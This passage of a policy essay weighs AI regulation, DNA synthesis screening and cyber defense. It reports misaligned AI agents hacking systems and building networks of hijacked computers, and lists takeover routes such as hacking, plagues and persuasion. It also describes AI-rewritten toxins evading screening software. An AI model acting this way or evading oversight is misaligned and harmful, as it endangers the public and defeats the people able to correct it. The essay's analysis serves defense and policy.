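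Buterin regards liability and the pause as temporary. He thinks whatever takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. Like Toner, he wants the delay so that people can finish building defenses.

### Dangers that nobody has listed

A threat-specific measure requires somebody to identify the threat. Screeners check DNA orders because they know an attacker might try to buy part of a virus. If a new model enables an attack that nobody has imagined, no agency will be guarding against it.

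The journalist Derek Thompson takes up this worry in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). He calls Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay one of the best and wisest things he has read about AI, and he agrees that the economy looks normal so far, with average growth and plenty of work for radiologists. But he asks what happens if they are wrong. He argues that if AI systems learn to build better AI systems, they could quickly develop frightening capabilities, whereas cars changed the world but didn't turn themselves into more dangerous technologies.

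In Narayanan and Kapoor's summary, Thompson points to the dangers in cybersecurity and biology and expects AI to become dangerous in many other fields. Even developers do not know in advance what a general-purpose model will be able to do. He concludes that governments may have to stop companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor complain, with some justification, that he is vague about which restrictions he wants. But they concede that their optimism about jobs depends on businesses taking a long time to reorganize around new tools, and that an attacker doesn't have to wait for that.

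The optimists reply that surprises are normal. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, cites cars and social media as earlier technologies whose social effects nobody could work out from the technology alone. Chatbots have already caused surprises, such as flattering models that reinforce some users' delusions, while the AI manipulation of elections that many people predicted would come soon has not happened. This record is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts, but it also supports Thompson's argument because it shows that harms can arrive that nobody had listed. The optimists can point out that society had time to respond to those harms, which might not be true of a new kind of weapon.

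They also reply that general rules often depend on lists too. A tester can measure only the abilities she thinks to test. Anthropic's draft bill, for instance, has a short list of dangers that could justify stopping a release. In *Radical Optionality*, the lawyers Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock raise a similar problem with the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against possible catastrophes before the science is settled. They object that a principle based on not knowing the risks gives officials little help in deciding what to regulate.

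The argument about unlisted dangers supports model rules much better when they don't depend on a complete list of dangers. Developers can release a model to a few customers first and watch what happens. They can also report serious incidents, including kinds that nobody expected. An official with the power to withdraw a model can do so in response to a new danger, provided the developer still controls the model. A fixed set of tests, however, would miss much the same dangers as a fixed set of defenses.

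### Who should do the work, and who should pay

It is much easier for a regulator to deal with the few companies that train frontier models than to get thousands of hospitals, utilities and suppliers to improve their defenses. Those companies also create the risk and make money from the models. A hospital that has to buy better security because of a product it neither built nor sold is in a similar position to a town that has to clean up after a factory upstream.

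Narayanan and Kapoor concede that restrictions on developers are "morally satisfying" because the burden falls mainly on the companies that create the risk. They also acknowledge that the president can impose such restrictions without Congress, for instance through the Defense Production Act, which gives him powers over private industry. Resilience, by contrast, requires new laws, money, cooperation between agencies and help for a very large number of organizations. They say the US government is not good at this after decades of adding procedures and giving more people the power to block decisions. By May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action even on measures both sides supported, such as transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

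They respond that the country needs to get better at ordinary policymaking anyway, because it will need that skill for every future technology. They also dispute the moral argument, since they hold the malicious user, not the company, responsible for the harm. They warn that governments that neglect resilience now may be forced into harsher and less effective controls later.

That advice is sensible for the next twenty years but less helpful for the next two. A plan needs a backup if it depends on the government becoming good at something it does badly, and rules on developers are an obvious candidate. Their reach would be limited, though, because an American law does not stop a foreign developer from publishing a model's weights. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), judges that OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that others will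 struggle to catch up. If he is right, rules on those two companies would cover many new capabilities when they first appear, but the hospitals would still need better security by the time open-weight models caught up.

The party that pays for a defense doesn't have to be the one that carries it out. Congress could tax frontier developers and spend the money on hospital security. Buterin's proposal to hold the owners of hijacked equipment liable would instead put the cost on those owners. That might work well for a cloud company that can afford good engineers, but it might bankrupt a small rural hospital.

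### Systems that act on their own

Better software and DNA screening can block some of what a misaligned AI system might attempt, but they do not change its goals. If an AI agent fails to order dangerous DNA from one company, it can try another company or another plan. Only the people who train and run the system can correct it or switch it off. Dario Amodei makes this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that keeping control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they are willing, or legally required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

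Buterin offers a partial reply by asking how an AI system would take over the world. It might hack computers, create a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. Defenses against human attackers would make all of these harder, so even someone who worries mainly about misalignment has a good reason to build them. They would help less if the system were clever enough to find a route nobody had thought of, or if its owners had already given it access to the computers it would otherwise have to hack. Buterin is also willing to consider a worldwide pause, which suggests that he doesn't expect the defenses to be ready in every case.

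Narayanan and Kapoor rely more on ordinary engineering and business incentives. They consider deceptive AI behavior an important engineering problem that developers can address during development and use. They also expect companies to try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, so an unreliable system would fail early. The Substack writer oliviahelens disputes this in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, arguing that companies in a race may tolerate errors if that makes them faster. The US military already uses AI widely and has asked Anthropic for access to its model for all lawful purposes. A system could also work reliably for years and cause a catastrophe only once.

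oliviahelens also objects to Narayanan and Kapoor setting catastrophic misalignment apart as speculative. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers briefly gave about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always either going to hit or not, and more measurements settled the matter. oliviahelens thinks AI is more like nuclear war, where the danger depends on many choices not yet made. Both comparisons are partly right. Experiments may show whether a certain training method produces deceptive models, but they can't show whether a company will use the method anyway.

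Governments may still have reason to regulate AI models even if misalignment is an engineering problem. Keeping airplanes in the air is also an engineering problem, and governments require manufacturers to show that they have solved it before passengers board.

### The developers ask for rules and a slower pace

In September 2026 some of the largest developers began asking for limits themselves. Reuters reported that OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules. Later that month Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that spending more on safety is no longer enough, and that companies must also improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can catch up.

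According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei changed his mind because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, misaligned agents might create lasting networks of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

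Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, who could check how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of that coordination is legally difficult without government support. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei believes that even one or two extra years, if researchers used them to work on alignment, could greatly reduce the danger.

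Toner wants a buffer so that hospitals, utilities and laboratories can prepare for a capability that will spread, while Amodei wants time for developers to understand and correct their own models. His plan concerns the frontier, where there are only a few companies to watch, and it can succeed even if older capabilities keep spreading. For the same reason, it does little by itself to protect a hospital from a criminal using last year's open-weight model.

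Amodei wants laws too, but he expects them to take time and asks companies to cooperate voluntarily in the meantime. Anthropic's existing policy proposals would give the government authority to intervene when a company deploys a model with significant risks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Amodei's second essay, published in November, sets out principles for legislation. He means the five elements he lists as a minimum, as Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, explains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei also opposes a broad federal override of state AI laws.

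Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call for a slower pace and promised to allow embedded evaluators. Elon Musk also endorsed it, but he thought research was unlikely to slow down and suggested that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, Outlook India reports. Withholding them might give defenders time to prepare for misuse. It would do much less to address misalignment, since a company could still use its most powerful model internally.

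Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins," according to Romero. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI development. That claim had some basis, because Amodei also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown.

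Readers have good reasons to be suspicious of a company that asks for rules on its own industry. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Romero notes that some readers took the essay as marketing. An established company may also welcome requirements that smaller rivals cannot afford, and an agreement among leading developers to slow down together looks a lot like a cartel. Embedded evaluators raise this concern much less because they do not stop anyone from competing.

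Mowshowitz criticizes Amodei for the opposite reason. He thinks Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate, and that the company is racing toward superintelligence while presenting itself as the leader of a race toward better behavior. He also says Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. The developers' statements are therefore decent evidence that people with close access to frontier models do not think outside defenses are enough, but much weaker evidence that the particular rules a developer proposes are right.

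### Resilience without "normal" AI

People can support most of Narayanan and Kapoor's resilience policy without believing that AI is a normal technology. oliviahelens argues that earlier inventions helped people think and act, whereas AI imitates thinking itself. On this view, slow adoption reflects how institutions work and shows little about what the technology will eventually do. oliviahelens still accepts that the conclusions about resilience and decentralization "can survive this". If AI is more dangerous than electricity, strong defenses matter even more. But the argument makes it harder to be confident that society can manage without major progress on alignment and governance.

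Winter and Bullock propose a middle course. They think that transformative AI is a real possibility within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows the best way to govern it. They conclude that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but build the ability to regulate well by requiring developers to report certain information, protecting employees who reveal dangers, and learning how to test frontier models. They also want officials to be able to update legal definitions quickly, which would partly answer Ball's and Buterin's complaint that thresholds go out of date.

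Winter and Bullock say that all this would impose negligible burdens on AI companies and be funded mostly by taxpayers. That is believable for training government staff or setting up a secure whistleblower channel, but less so for mandatory testing, one of their options, given Ball's point about the cost of delay. Their plan also needs someone to decide when the case for stronger rules has become clear, and with open-weight models that decision could easily come too late.

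## DNA synthesis screening

Almost everyone in this dispute supports DNA synthesis screening. Ball recommended it in 2024 as part of his alternative to regulating models, and Toner listed it among the things defenders could do with extra time. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind asked Congress to make it compulsory. Supporters have also had two decades to try it voluntarily, so it is a good test of how much a narrow measure can achieve.

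### What happens to an order

A virus is a stretch of genetic code in a protein shell, and the code is often short. The virus that causes Covid has about 30,000 bases, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA, while the human genome has 3 billion. Anyone can find many viral sequences online, and a company that makes synthetic DNA can turn them into physical molecules. Microbiologists who built the poliovirus from scratch in 2002 spent $300,000. The same genetic material would now cost less than $1,000, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio for the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

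When a customer submits a sequence, the supplier's software compares it with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, an employee has to review it, and many matches turn out to be false alarms. Gammack, who runs a company that makes synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that the supplier then investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the sequence.

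The customer check matters because a supplier can't tell from the sequence alone what someone will do with it. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus. The supplier can look up the customer's employer and publications and check the customer's name against sanctions lists. It can then ship, delay or refuse the order. If it keeps records and reports suspicious orders, the police can also investigate a customer who has already tried other suppliers.

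Comparing sequences is cheap, and suppliers can get free software to do it. Checking customers costs more because people have done most of it by hand. IFP cites a study that put the cost at $14.04 per customer with a human reviewer and $1.18 with an AI system assisting. A typical gene costs between $70 and $210, so for a new customer placing one order, the human check would add 7 to 20 percent to the price and the AI-assisted check would add less than 2 percent.

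Suppliers also screen against different databases, because no government has specified in enough detail which sequences are dangerous. A supplier loses legitimate customers if it flags too much and may ship dangerous DNA if it flags too little. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a voluntary group of suppliers, toolmakers and scientists, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk in the hope that regulators will adopt its list.

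Benchtop synthesizers are harder to screen because they print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so no supplier sees the order. The manufacturer can check whoever buys the machine, but that reveals little about what someone will print on it three years later. A stronger control is to have the machine send every job to a screening service and print only after the service approves. IFP says that cryptography can make this work even for machines without an internet connection, and that manufacturers would find the control far easier to build in now than to add later. When the essay appeared, nobody was working on the problem full-time.

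The Sentinel Bio staff and their research partners compared DNA with more than 200 other possible points of intervention, from pipettes to safety cabinets. They preferred DNA because almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it, whereas restricting a special kind of laboratory mouse, for example, would only push an attacker toward a different virus. An order for DNA also reveals much more about a customer's purpose than an order for petri dishes. And only about 200 companies worldwide make gene-length pieces, most of them in a few countries.

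### How much AI helps a novice

Screening would be worth having without AI, but it becomes more urgent if AI gives more people the skill to use the DNA they order. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. OpenAI's o3 did very well on the Virology Capabilities Test, which consists of questions that experts wrote about practical laboratory problems. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that AI systems now beat virologists with doctorates on questions of this kind. But a person who answers such questions correctly may still fail at the laboratory work, for example by killing the cells in the dish.

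*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment with 153 people recruited around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet without AI tools. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants were not given a protocol, and the staff who judged their samples did not know who had used a model.

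Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, as did five of the 76 without models (6.6 percent). The models made no measurable difference to the main result. However, Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. They calculate that, because so few people finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

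The smaller results mostly favor the models. In cell culture, 69 percent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without, and those with models finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from a reduction of about a quarter to a 2.6-fold increase. These results suggest that the models of mid-2025 helped novices somewhat but did not give them the skills of a virologist.

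The trial also suggests why biological attacks are rare. Novices had trouble picking the right reagents from an inventory, and the models often recommended the wrong ones or produced incorrect DNA sequences, errors that a beginner can't easily spot. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like. Participants with models found them less useful by week eight than in week two, while those without them became more convinced that they were at a disadvantage.

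Real attackers would face further obstacles that Hong and colleagues removed. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, received the DNA fragments from the researchers, and did not have to combine the separate tasks into a single project. Another possible explanation, which no laboratory trial can test, is that the people able to do this work do not want to kill anyone.

These results should not reassure anyone for long. Nine of the 153 beginners completed the central tasks in about 156 hours of laboratory time. The models are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Sentinel Bio, which helped pay for the trial, would bet that it is the last of its kind to find no clear effect. The trial also did not test screening, because the participants never had to buy DNA.

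### Whether suppliers catch dangerous orders

Journalists and researchers have tested suppliers by trying to buy DNA they should not have been able to get. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, recount that in 2006 a seller supplied a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequately vetting the buyer. The Sentinel Bio staff report that almost twenty years later, a supplier sent a short piece of the Ebola genome to their coworking space without asking any questions.

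Anecdotes like these cannot show how common the failures are. IFP mentions a 2025 study suggesting that many suppliers shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening, but experts argued fiercely about its methods. IFP also says that several unpublished tests reached the same general conclusion, and that some companies that claim to screen do it badly. The Sentinel Bio staff worked on one of those tests and reviewed two others. They sensibly keep the details secret, because publishing them would tell attackers which suppliers to use, but this also means that outsiders cannot check the findings.

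Together with the trial, these tests suggest that lack of skill probably did more than screening to protect the public in 2025. A determined buyer could often get the DNA but would then have struggled to use it. If AI makes the DNA easier to use, getting it needs to become much harder.

AI may also make screening easier to fool. Wittmann and colleagues tested this in an October 2025 paper in *Science*. *KI-Chefs fordern Gesetz gegen Biowaffen*, an article in the German web magazine Dr. Web, reports that the team used freely available AI tools to rewrite 72 controlled toxins into more than 70,000 variants. Some screening programs missed many of the variants, and others missed nearly all of them. The software's developers then released a patch. Stewart, a grantmaker who used to research catastrophic risks, writes in *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* that a recent test suggested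 such patches could catch most sequences that current AI tools disguise.

The two accounts of the paper differ on whether the redesigned proteins would still have worked. Dr. Web says that they kept their function. IFP reports that a few harmless proteins, redesigned in a similar way, did not reliably keep theirs in laboratory tests. IFP's version is more specific and probably more trustworthy. The paper is therefore much better evidence that a redesigned toxin can get past the screening software than that it would remain dangerous. Toxins also don't spread from person to person, so the result is only indirectly relevant to pandemics.

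For now, IFP considers redesigned sequences a less pressing problem than suppliers that do not screen, because a buyer can order a dangerous sequence from those suppliers without using AI to disguise it. IFP doesn't expect this to last. In 2025 researchers used an AI model called Evo 2 to design working viruses that infect bacteria, and some were different enough from anything in nature to count as new species. Checking orders against a list of known pathogens does little to catch a new virus, so developers are building software that predicts what a sequence would do, instead of checking only what it resembles. Sentinel Bio has a stake in this approach because it has funded one of the developers, Fourth Eon Bio.

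### What 80 percent coverage would achieve

The Sentinel Bio staff want more than 80 percent of companies that sell synthetic DNA or benchtop machines to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want 90 percent of suppliers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. They base the first target partly on a model they built with biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande. It simulates an attacker who may give up before ordering, find a supplier that doesn't screen, get past one that does, or get caught and perhaps try again. In the model, going from 10 to 20 percent coverage accomplishes almost nothing, while the benefit grows quickly above 50 or 60 percent. They call 80 percent "more of a target than a threshold", and say that 75 percent would also help a great deal.

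Suppose that 80 percent of suppliers screen orders and that each of these catches 90 percent of dangerous ones. If an attacker picks a supplier at random, screening stops the order 72 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72). Now suppose that the attacker makes three independent tries, needs only one to succeed, and faces no consequences after a refusal. All three tries fail 37 percent of the time (0.72³ ≈ 0.37), so the attacker gets the DNA 63 percent of the time.

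The table varies the share of suppliers that screen. Its last column assumes that suppliers report refused orders and that the police stop the attacker in half of those cases. All these inputs are illustrative, not measured.

| Suppliers that screen | Chance of stopping one order | Attacker succeeds within three tries, without reporting | Attacker succeeds within three tries, with reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
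| 50% | 45% | 91% | 70% |
| 80% | 72% | 63% | 42% |
| 100% | 90% | 27% | 17% |

At 80 percent coverage, reporting cuts the attacker's chance of success by a third without any improvement in the software. But an attacker who knows which supplier does not screen will succeed every time in the first two rows, with or without reporting, and only full coverage removes the option of using such a supplier.

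Some of the assumptions overstate how well screening works, and others understate it. A serious attacker would not choose suppliers at random, but some people would never place the order if they thought they might go to prison. The attempts also may not be independent. If suppliers use the same software, a sequence that one refuses will probably be refused by the others, which makes repeat orders less useful. But a sequence that gets past the software would get past it at almost every supplier.

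IFP hopes that secrecy will make up for incomplete coverage. If attackers can't tell which DNA providers screen orders, any order might lead the police to them. IFP's example is LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that lets police track stolen cars. Auto theft fell sharply in cities that adopted it, even though fewer than 2 percent of cars had one. But a car thief steals repeatedly and eventually gets caught even if the risk per theft is small, while someone planning a single attack needs only one delivery. The Sentinel Bio staff's model suggests that coverage as low as LoJack's would be nearly useless for DNA.

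According to Dr. Web, members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group whose members have agreed to screen, account for about 80 percent of the world's synthesis capacity. That does not meet the 80 percent target, which counts companies rather than capacity. The number of companies matters because an attacker looking for a careless supplier can use a small one. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, count more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, a broader group than IFP's 200 makers of gene-length DNA, and find that only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without publicizing it, as IFP would want.

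### American law up to November 2026

For most of its history, DNA screening in the United States was voluntary. The health department published guidance in 2010 and updated it in 2023. In April 2024 the Biden administration issued a framework that told federally funded researchers to buy only from suppliers that screened. Suppliers could simply declare that they complied. The framework still influenced companies abroad. IFP mentions a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants.

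*A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes how the 2024 rules were meant to get stricter. From April 2025, suppliers would check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA). From October 13, 2026, they would check sequences as short as 50 nucleotides, look for sequences with dangerous functions even if they came from no listed pathogen, and try to detect short sequences that someone could assemble into a longer dangerous one.

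On May 5, 2025, a few days after the planned start of the first stage, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. It gave the White House science office 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and was also meant to extend screening to research without federal funding. The office missed the deadline by 15 months. Eleven days before the second stage, Ram (2026) complained in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that suppliers still lacked the guidance they needed to judge sequences by their function.

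The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on November 5, 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), sets out the main requirements. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

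NSTM-6 addresses several weaknesses of the older system. NIST will maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test suppliers by trying to get orders past them, so suppliers' assurances about their own screening are no longer enough. Verified screeners will report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorized, except for limited offline use under conditions NIST checks. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

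But NSTM-6 binds only recipients of federal funds. A private company or a hobbyist can buy from anyone, and a supplier with only private customers has no duty to screen them. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. The people most likely to misuse DNA are also unlikely to have a federal grant. The policy could still hinder them indirectly if suppliers decide it is simpler to screen everyone. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt hopes they will, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*.

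Certification may also undermine the secrecy that IFP wants. Grant recipients must be able to find out which suppliers have certificates, and an attacker could probably find out too. Some suppliers without certificates might still screen, but the attacker would have far fewer suppliers to try. Requiring every supplier to screen would avoid this problem.

The experts in the Chinese report raise other problems. Esvelt thinks the 50-nucleotide limit leaves a gap, because an attacker could buy shorter pieces. The limit could be lower, since IFP says that SecureDNA, a free screening tool, can check pieces of 30 nucleotides with few false alarms. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the rules for benchtop machines apply only to new ones. Manufacturers may offer to replace or buy back the rest, but they don't have to. Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the change from voluntary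 to verified screening real progress, but he doubts that NIST will get enough money for all the work it must do in a short time.

Congress could close the largest gap by passing the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced on January 29, 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen their orders and customers, regardless of who pays for the research. It would also set up a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools (The National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). Auditors would run adversarial tests on suppliers that sell to American customers (AEI, *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*).

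The House has its own bipartisan bill, H.R. 10197. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and extend the rules to resellers and makers of benchtop machines. NTI's version would give the Commerce Department one year to issue binding rules and have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences. Neither bill had passed when NTI published this advice on November 12, and NTI was already hoping for a law early in the next Congress. Bills that have not become law lapse when that Congress convenes in January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

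An open letter of June 3, 2026 was the strongest public push, calling on Congress to require both screening and recordkeeping. Its signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize for designing proteins. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a notice from one of the letter's organizers, stresses that heads of American DNA manufacturers signed too. The signatories warned that AI may lower the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of most people's reach. They described screening as one of the least restrictive ways to respond and asked Congress to act during its current session.

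### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union may pass a broader rule than the American one. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act of December 2025 would apply to every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU, according to Mehta and Hopkins. National governments would audit suppliers and could fine them up to 5 percent of their worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the act in 2027. Britain has had voluntary guidance since 2024, and IFP says the government made mandatory screening a priority in 2025.

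China has about a third of the world's DNA synthesis suppliers and no national screening policy. Some of its largest companies, including BGI, belong to the industry consortium and say they screen. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* recommends raising screening in the two governments' AI talks, partly because neither side would have to give up much. It also points out that Chinese developers release more open models, which makes safeguards on the models harder to maintain. That gives both governments more reason to control access to synthetic DNA.

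The United States has some influence over foreign suppliers even without an agreement. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. Foreign suppliers that want this business would have to follow American rules, which Mehta and Hopkins think could reduce the risk from about half of global orders. Such rules work well for suppliers that want to sell to American universities, but an attacker abroad can order from a supplier that doesn't.

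### The objection from biotech

People in biotech have reasons to resent the enthusiasm for screening. They could argue that AI companies created the new danger and are now promoting a solution that another industry pays for. ChinaTalk counts it as an advantage that DNA suppliers bear the cost instead of model developers, but a skeptical supplier would object to that. A small company has to investigate customers, delay their orders and sometimes refuse them. If an attacker can go to a foreign supplier or use an old benchtop machine, screening may be expensive and provide little protection.

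The complaint about theater has some support from advocates of screening. Mehta and Hopkins warn that without reliable ways to measure whether screening tools work, a mandate may only produce paperwork. They also see a risk that rules will favor large suppliers, which can afford compliance staff. Large manufacturers' support for a mandate could reflect public spirit or a wish for fewer competitors.

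The claim about cost is weaker. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) replies that many companies already screen voluntarily, so the cost can't be ruinous, and that a universal rule would stop careless suppliers from undercutting them. Greater demand for screening services should also lower their price. Gammack, who works in the industry, argues much the same. He admits screening is costly and loses his company some sales, but wants Congress to require it because a competitor that skips the checks may get the order instead.

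Supporters also cite a study by RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. According to IFP, the study estimates that Britain would gain £3.50 for every pound spent on mandatory screening, mainly by avoiding pandemic damage. Such calculations depend heavily on how likely a deliberate pandemic is and how many attempts screening would stop, and nobody knows either number. They are mainly useful for showing that the costs are small enough to justify screening even if the chance of preventing a disaster is low.

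The suspicion about the AI companies' motives is reasonable. If the letter had been their only proposal, it would look like an attempt to direct regulators toward another industry. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked for binding rules on themselves, and DNA manufacturers were asking for a mandate before the letter appeared. The worry about cost is about who should pay, and it doesn't weaken the case for screening. A fair response would be to make AI developers contribute, perhaps by funding free tools for small suppliers.

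NSTM-6 partly addresses the objection that screening is theater by having NIST test suppliers instead of trusting them. Whether it does so in practice will depend on NIST's budget. The objection is strongest against a rule like the 2024 framework, under which a supplier could promise to screen, do it badly and keep its customers.

### Routes that screening does not touch

Someone who already has a dangerous pathogen does not need to order its genome. IFP ranks live pathogens as a chokepoint about as important as synthetic DNA, because modifying an existing virus or bacterium is far easier than building one from scratch. Gronvall notes in the Chinese report that biologists can also alter DNA in many ways without synthesizing it. Screening cannot prevent someone from stealing a pathogen from a laboratory or collecting one from nature, so separate controls on pathogen collections would have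 to cover those routes.

Screening also does little to stop governments. Mehta and Hopkins note that American intelligence agencies have reported active biological weapons programs abroad. A state with its own laboratories can make its own DNA and has no reason to buy it from a company that might report the order to the FBI. Screening works best against individuals and small groups, who are also the people AI is most likely to help.

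Companies that do laboratory work for hire are another gap. A customer might send a plan to one of them, or to a remotely controlled automated laboratory, and never handle the DNA. IFP wants these companies to check their customers too. Such checks could catch some of the people who, like Hong and colleagues' novices, lack the skills to do the work themselves.

Gronvall would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which help against any outbreak, including a natural one. The Sentinel Bio staff agree that such defenses are the long-term solution. They see screening as a way to gain time, because many poor countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of Covid vaccines, even though those vaccines reached people faster than any before them.

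They do not treat screening as a substitute for controls on AI either. They expect some risk to remain even at 80 or 90 percent coverage, and they list biological AI models among the other things that need controls and monitoring. Stewart reports that only 3 percent of AI tools for biological design had any safety measures in 2025. Researchers at RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience considered 13 tools high-risk, and eight of those were open-source.

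## Cyber defense

Cyberattacks have no chokepoint comparable to ordering synthetic DNA, so defenders have to protect the targets themselves. AI can help attackers and defenders find the same software vulnerabilities, and the outcome depends on which side can use a discovery first.

### From finding a flaw to fixing it

Suppose a model finds a flaw in a program that thousands of hospitals use. An attacker with access to the model can start planning a break-in the same day, but defenders have much more to do. They have to confirm that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it, and report it to the people who maintain the program's code. The maintainers then have to write a patch, make sure it doesn't break anything else, and release it. Finally, every hospital has to install the patch, because an attacker needs only one unpatched hospital, and installing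 it may mean switching off a system that doctors are using.

Attackers can also learn from a patch that there was a flaw and roughly where to look. Researchers therefore conventionally keep a new flaw secret for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if the maintainers produce one within those 90 days, as Anthropic explains in a May 2026 update on its bug-finding program. The convention works only if nobody else finds the flaw during the wait, which becomes less likely as more people use models that are good at finding flaws.

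Defenders have some advantages. A software company can read code it keeps secret from attackers, and it can use a model to check a new version before releasing it. A single patch protects everyone who installs it. A company that checks its code with the best available model and fixes the flaws it finds may leave attackers little to discover. Volunteers who maintain free software in their spare time benefit less, and a hospital with old equipment that no longer gets patches may not benefit at all.

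### The precedent of automated bug-finding tools

In a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders have coped with a change like this before. They write that fuzzers and symbolic execution engines have been "superhuman" at finding flaws for years. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs and records which ones make it crash, while a symbolic execution engine works out which inputs would lead a program down each possible path. Anyone can download these tools, including criminals, but they became mainly defensive because the cyber-defense community funded most of their development and defenders had deeper access to the systems they were testing.

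This precedent applies fairly well to a language model that reads code and reports flaws. But a fuzzer provides the input that caused the crash, so a maintainer can run it to confirm the problem. A model can write a convincing description of a flaw that doesn't exist, and a maintainer may need hours to discover that the report is false.

The precedent fits AI agents less well. An agent is a system that takes a series of actions on its own, and some agents can now attempt a whole attack. A fuzzer does only one early step, finding crashes. A skilled person still has to turn a crash into a way in, move from one computer to the next and find something worth stealing. Few criminals can do all that, which has limited the damage from publicly available bug-finding tools. An agent that does these later steps removes much of that limit.

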